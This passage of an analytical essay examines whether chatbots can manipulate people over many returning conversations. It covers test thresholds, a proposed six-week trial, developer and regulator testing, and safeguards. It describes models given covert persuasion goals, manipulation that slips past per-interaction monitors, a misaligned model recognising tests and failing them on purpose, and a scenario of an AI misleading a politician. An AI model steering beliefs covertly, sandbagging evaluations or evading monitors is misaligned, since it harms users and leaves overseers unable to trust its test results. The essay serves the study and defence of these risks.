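| The model cannot run a timed deception in several steps | News of earlier steps, if she happens to mention them | Least | Tests in which order and timing matter and the user reveals only part of what has happened |
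| The model failed direct tests of manipulation | Whatever the test let her bring back | Hardly at all if people could return, a great deal if they could not | Tests that allow people to return |
| The model cannot shift a returning person's beliefs over weeks | Memory, contact, subject and the accumulated change | Most | Trials that last for weeks and have a comparison group |

The claim about timed deception holds up best, because a model with only a fixed disposition cannot delay a request until next week. The main threats to this claim are on the model's side, where product memory can record which steps the model has taken and planning ability is improving quickly. A developer would have to retest it for every new model, with memory switched on.

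A model's forgetting and poor planning give almost no support to the claim about beliefs, since neither stops a returning person from building on what she already thinks. The claim could still be true if the model has too little effect in each conversation, or if people keep too little of that effect until the next one. These are facts about people, so a developer cannot establish them by testing the model's memory.

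A developer who argues that its model has no goal of its own to steer anyone towards is addressing only manipulation that the model starts by itself. A company or a criminal can write a goal into the standing instructions that software adds to every new thread, which gives all the conversations the same direction. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive anyone. It still changed more people's beliefs about public policy and investments than one-sided information cards did.

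Direct tests are supposed to resemble the real deployment, and in most deployments people can come back for more conversations. A test with one conversation per person is therefore incomplete, no matter how badly the model does at manipulating people.

### The 0.1% threshold over fifty conversations

As an example of a passing result, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Evaluators would need about 4,600 attempts at each task, with no successes, to reach that confidence.

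If a task is one conversation and a person has fifty of them, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. To keep the total at 0.1%, the rate per conversation would have to be about 0.002%, and showing that would take about 230,000 attempts without a success. The paper gives one in a million per year as an example of an acceptable risk of a model copying its weights to the outside. At 0.1% per attempt, one attempt a year would carry a thousand times that risk unless other safeguards stopped it.

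This is the ordinary problem of repeating a small risk, and it would be the same if fifty strangers had one conversation each. Target-carried continuity adds a different problem because the conversations are no longer independent. By the fiftieth conversation, the first forty-nine may have changed the user, and a test of first conversations does not measure how she will respond then.

The table shows how much this could matter. In every row, the first conversation has a 0.1% chance of success.

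| What happens to the odds of success | Chance in the 50th conversation | Chance of at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| They rise by a tenth with each conversation, and she keeps the whole increase | 9.7% | 68% |
| They rise by a tenth with each conversation, but she keeps only 90% of the accumulated increase (in log-odds) across each gap | 0.23% | 9.7% |
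| They fall by a tenth with each conversation, because she grows warier | Less than 0.001% | 1.0% |

A study that gave each person one conversation would report 0.1% in all four cases. The rises and falls are invented, so the table does not show which row is closest to reality.

Differences between people can also make the 4.9% too high. The 0.1% may reflect one person in a thousand who always gives in, while everyone else never does. Fifty conversations with one randomly chosen person would then still carry a 0.1% risk, but a company with 1,000 employees would have a 63% chance of employing at least one person who always gives in.

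Evaluators could avoid this difficulty by treating each series of conversations as a single task, so that the 0.1% covers everything that happens in, say, six weeks. Each attempt would then take six weeks, and every task on the list would need about 4,600 people.

### A trial in which people choose whether to return

A smaller trial could at least measure whether influence builds up. The trials described earlier mostly paid people to come back, and several gave them a topic or a list to choose from. A better design would give participants free access to a chatbot for six weeks and let them decide when to use it and what to discuss. Researchers would pay them only for filling in short surveys on fixed dates, whether or not they had used the chatbot, so that people who stopped after a day would still report their beliefs.

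Each participant would first be given a list of questions to which either answer is harmless, and would pick several that she cared about but had not settled. Researchers would then randomly assign participants to combinations of three conditions.

| What varies | Settings | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Neutral, sycophantic, or directed to favour one answer | Whether people stay put, drift apart or move the same way |
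| Product memory | Off or on | What the software adds to what people bring back themselves |
| Notes | Pasting saved text blocked or allowed | What written records add to unaided memory |

A coin toss would decide which answer the directed model favoured, so that a general change in public opinion could not be mistaken for steering. The model would try to influence each participant's answer to only one question, and her other answers would show how much her opinions changed without steering. A control group would answer the same surveys without using the chatbot.

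The main outcome would be how far beliefs had moved by the end of the six weeks. Participants would also rate their beliefs just before and after each conversation, which would give a direct estimate of r, the share of a change that lasts until the next conversation. Since repeated questions can themselves make people think harder about a subject, half the participants should skip those extra ratings. The researchers would also record:

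- how often people returned;
- who first raised the chosen question in each thread;
- how much of the earlier conversations each opening message conveyed;
- whether people took some harmless action on the belief, such as signing a petition.

The analysis would have to compare everyone assigned to the directed model with everyone assigned to the neutral one. Comparing only those who kept coming back would confuse the model's influence with self-selection. The groups with memory off and pasting blocked are decisive for the argument from forgetting. If beliefs in the directed group keep shifting after the first conversation, forgetting has not prevented a campaign. An end to the shifting would be evidence for the argument that does not exist now, at least for that model and those subjects.

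If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the trial would need about 1,090 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Testing three versions of the model would therefore take about 3,300 people, and the same people could be used for the comparisons of memory and notes. Testing whether memory makes a directed model more effective would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

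### Ethical limits and simulated users

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment. They invented the investment funds and food supplements that participants chose between, and debriefed everyone afterwards with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. A six-week trial would need stricter rules, because participants live with the altered belief for longer and may act on it or pass it on to people who never receive the debriefing. The directed model should make no false claims and avoid the topics of participants' health and relationships. An independent monitor should be able to stop the trial for anyone who becomes distressed or starts using the chatbot for many hours a day.

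Research ethics rules protect participants but weaken the safety argument. Dassanayake and colleagues call for control evaluations to use test subjects at least as susceptible as the most susceptible person the safeguards must protect. For a public chatbot, that would include people close to a mental health crisis, whom an ethics committee would normally exclude. They also doubt that researchers could try blackmail, bribery or coercion on human participants, and suggest using another AI system as the target instead.

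Simulated users let researchers study the model's behavior without leading any real person to believe something false. Researchers can send thousands of identical opening messages and check whether the model pushes in the same direction each time. They can also vary how much the simulated user reveals about earlier steps to find out how little information the model needs to continue a sequence.

But the programmer decides whether a simulated user returns and what it retains. Those are the two things that matter most, so a simulation of a six-week campaign would mostly reproduce the programmer's assumptions about them. Simulated users can also distort the model's side of the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in Gemini's replies to simulated people than in its replies to real ones.

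### What developers and regulators test now

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current version, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", adding to expected harm on a severe scale. This wording could cover several conversations, but it does not require testers to hold more than one. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory.

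Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the capabilities to cause severe harm. For manipulation, this is in practice an inability argument. The framework lists manipulation under misuse, while its thresholds for misaligned models concern stealth and the automation of AI research. A chatbot that steers people because of its own disposition, without a malicious user directing it, fits neither category well.

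Akbulut and colleagues explain the testing behind the results for Gemini 3 Pro. Their study covers nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief, then either read one-sided cards or talked to the model for at least five exchanges, and then rated the belief again. They could also use some of their bonus payment to support their choice, for instance by giving it to a campaign group. The study describes only one session per person.

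Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version with only a covert goal strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one domain or country may not hold in another. For the same reason, we shouldn't assume that results from one session hold for forty.

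The researchers also counted manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. Gemini used them in 30.3% of replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. Beliefs changed about equally often in both cases, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. A low count of manipulative techniques is therefore poor evidence that a model has little influence.

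Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on harmful manipulation that includes outside testing. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the list of thresholds that Google cannot rule out the model approaching. The list covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and stealth, but not manipulation, so Google appears to consider Argon safely below that threshold. How far this applies to returning users depends on whether the tests let anyone come back for another conversation. thezvi also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and a misaligned model that recognises a test of its abilities could fail it on purpose.

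xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. OpenAI went the other way in April 2025, when it took persuasion off the list of risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) asks OpenAI to make its safety thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders. A measurable threshold for manipulation would have to specify a period, since a limit per conversation permits far more than the same limit per person per year.

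In an outside test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions, including radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. In August 2025, even the most cautious model they tested tried to persuade in about a quarter of clearly harmful cases. The test measures whether a model is willing to persuade, so it is evidence about trustworthiness, but it does not show what would happen to someone who kept talking to the model.

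The EU AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. Such a definition covers slow harm in principle, but the harm may appear only after weeks of use, and a developer who tests only single sessions before release will not see it.

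### Safeguards for people who return

A model's lack of memory across conversations may limit its ability to protect users more than its ability to influence them. It needs only the man's opening message to reinforce his belief about his sister, but it would need information about his earlier conversations to detect that this is his fortieth about her.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that existing safety frameworks largely miss reliance that deepens over weeks, because they judge replies one at a time and look for acute crises. Dassanayake and colleagues raise a similar problem inside companies, where manipulation spread over many interactions could get past a monitor built to spot single anomalies. One safeguard they propose is to remove personal information from the model's input so that it cannot build a profile of an employee, but this would also remove the signs of such a pattern. A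 company could prevent profiling and still detect patterns if a separate system kept the history and the model that talks to people never saw it.

Showing the model the history is not a reliable alternative, because in tests by Nicholls and colleagues it made some models safer but GPT-4o much riskier.

| Safeguard | What the software has to store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders of how much someone uses the chatbot | Times and number of conversations | Users may know already and carry on |
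| Limit on the length of a thread | Nothing beyond the thread | The user can open another |
| Limit on conversations per week | A count | Takes support away from people who have no other |
| Review across conversations | Themes, and which way the replies leaned | Privacy and false alarms |

Reminders intrude least on privacy but probably do little by themselves. In the interviews by Vecchione and colleagues, recognising their growing reliance rarely led people to stop. One participant noticed it only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. Someone who chats for twenty minutes a day will also never see a reminder that appears after an hour.

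Ending long threads removes the chatbot's earlier text, which had the largest average influence in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, but it doesn't affect what the user remembers. Limiting how often someone can use the chatbot gives their beliefs time to fade. In the earlier example of gradual forgetting, one message every four days was enough to reach 99% confidence, but one a week was not. The limit would work only if the user did not use another company's chatbot in between.

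Reviewing conversations together addresses the problem most directly. Software could label each chat by its theme and the side the replies took, then alert the user when many chats had given one-sided support to the same belief. The man might learn that he had discussed his sister in 14 of his last 20 chats, and that the chatbot was the first to suggest jealousy. He would then be less likely to mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

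Companies already review accounts for other purposes. According to thezvi, Google watches for intentional misuse after releasing a model and acts against offending accounts. To find users who are coming to harm, companies would have to read deeply personal conversations by people who have broken no rule.

False alarms make the loss of privacy worse. OpenAI estimates that 700 users in a million show signs of a psychotic or manic crisis in a given week. Suppose a reviewing system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if the only result is a private note to the user, but not if a company employee reads the chats or contacts the police.

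The software could keep the labels on the user's own device, delete them after a few months and let her switch the feature off, though the users who most need the alert may be the first to switch it off. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that employers also use anonymous feedback and interviews with staff, which can detect shifts in attitudes across a company without anyone reading chats.

### Replies from defenders of inability arguments

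Defenders can accept most of this and still argue that the danger is small because few people are susceptible. This argument is weak for public chatbots, since 0.1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 1.2 million people. It is stronger for an attack that depends on a few specific people. If one person in a thousand would give in, and only ten employees have the necessary access, the chance that at least one of them would give in is about 1%. But nobody has measured the real share of susceptible people, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effects in seemingly vulnerable groups.

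Another reply is that people have friends, newspapers and other advisers. Google DeepMind relies on this when it recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, citing the slower pace of the harm and the viability of social defences. Such defences can be strong. In the worked example with one message per conversation, a person who forgets nothing reaches 99% confidence after 12 conversations, or after 22 if a friend makes an equally strong objection after every second conversation. If the friend does so after every conversation, the person's confidence never exceeds 60%.

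*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* disputes that friends and other sources will correct the error. It describes an AI that convinces a politician over a month that a loyal adviser is undermining him. The AI has usually been right before, and it also picks the counterarguments he sees and helps write the reports and letters that seem to confirm its claim. The scenario depends on AI far more capable than today's. The essay also cites tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe, but they had a financial reason to, so the example is weak evidence about trust in an adviser.

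The essay is more convincing on how social defences fail. A friend's objection helps only if the target hears it and trusts the friend. Someone who believes his sister is jealous will discount what she says, and he may have stopped telling her anything. But the essay accepts that persuading many people is harder when copies of a model share no memory, and it advises governments against large shared memory stores. Forgetting does offer some protection when a campaign depends on telling several people consistent stories.

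The best defense of inability arguments is that a catastrophe usually requires a particular person to take a particular action, often at a particular time, and the continuity supplied by manipulated users does little to bring that about. For such attacks, a developer can still argue that a model plans too poorly to succeed, provided the developer has tested its planning recently and with memory switched on.

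Some routes to catastrophe don't require any single employee to act at a given hour. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a gradual change in a company's culture, in which staff come to see safety rules as obstacles to progress. The change builds up in the attitudes of people who talk to the same model every working day. To rule this out, a developer would have to track its own employees' attitudes over months and compare them with those of a group that uses the model less.
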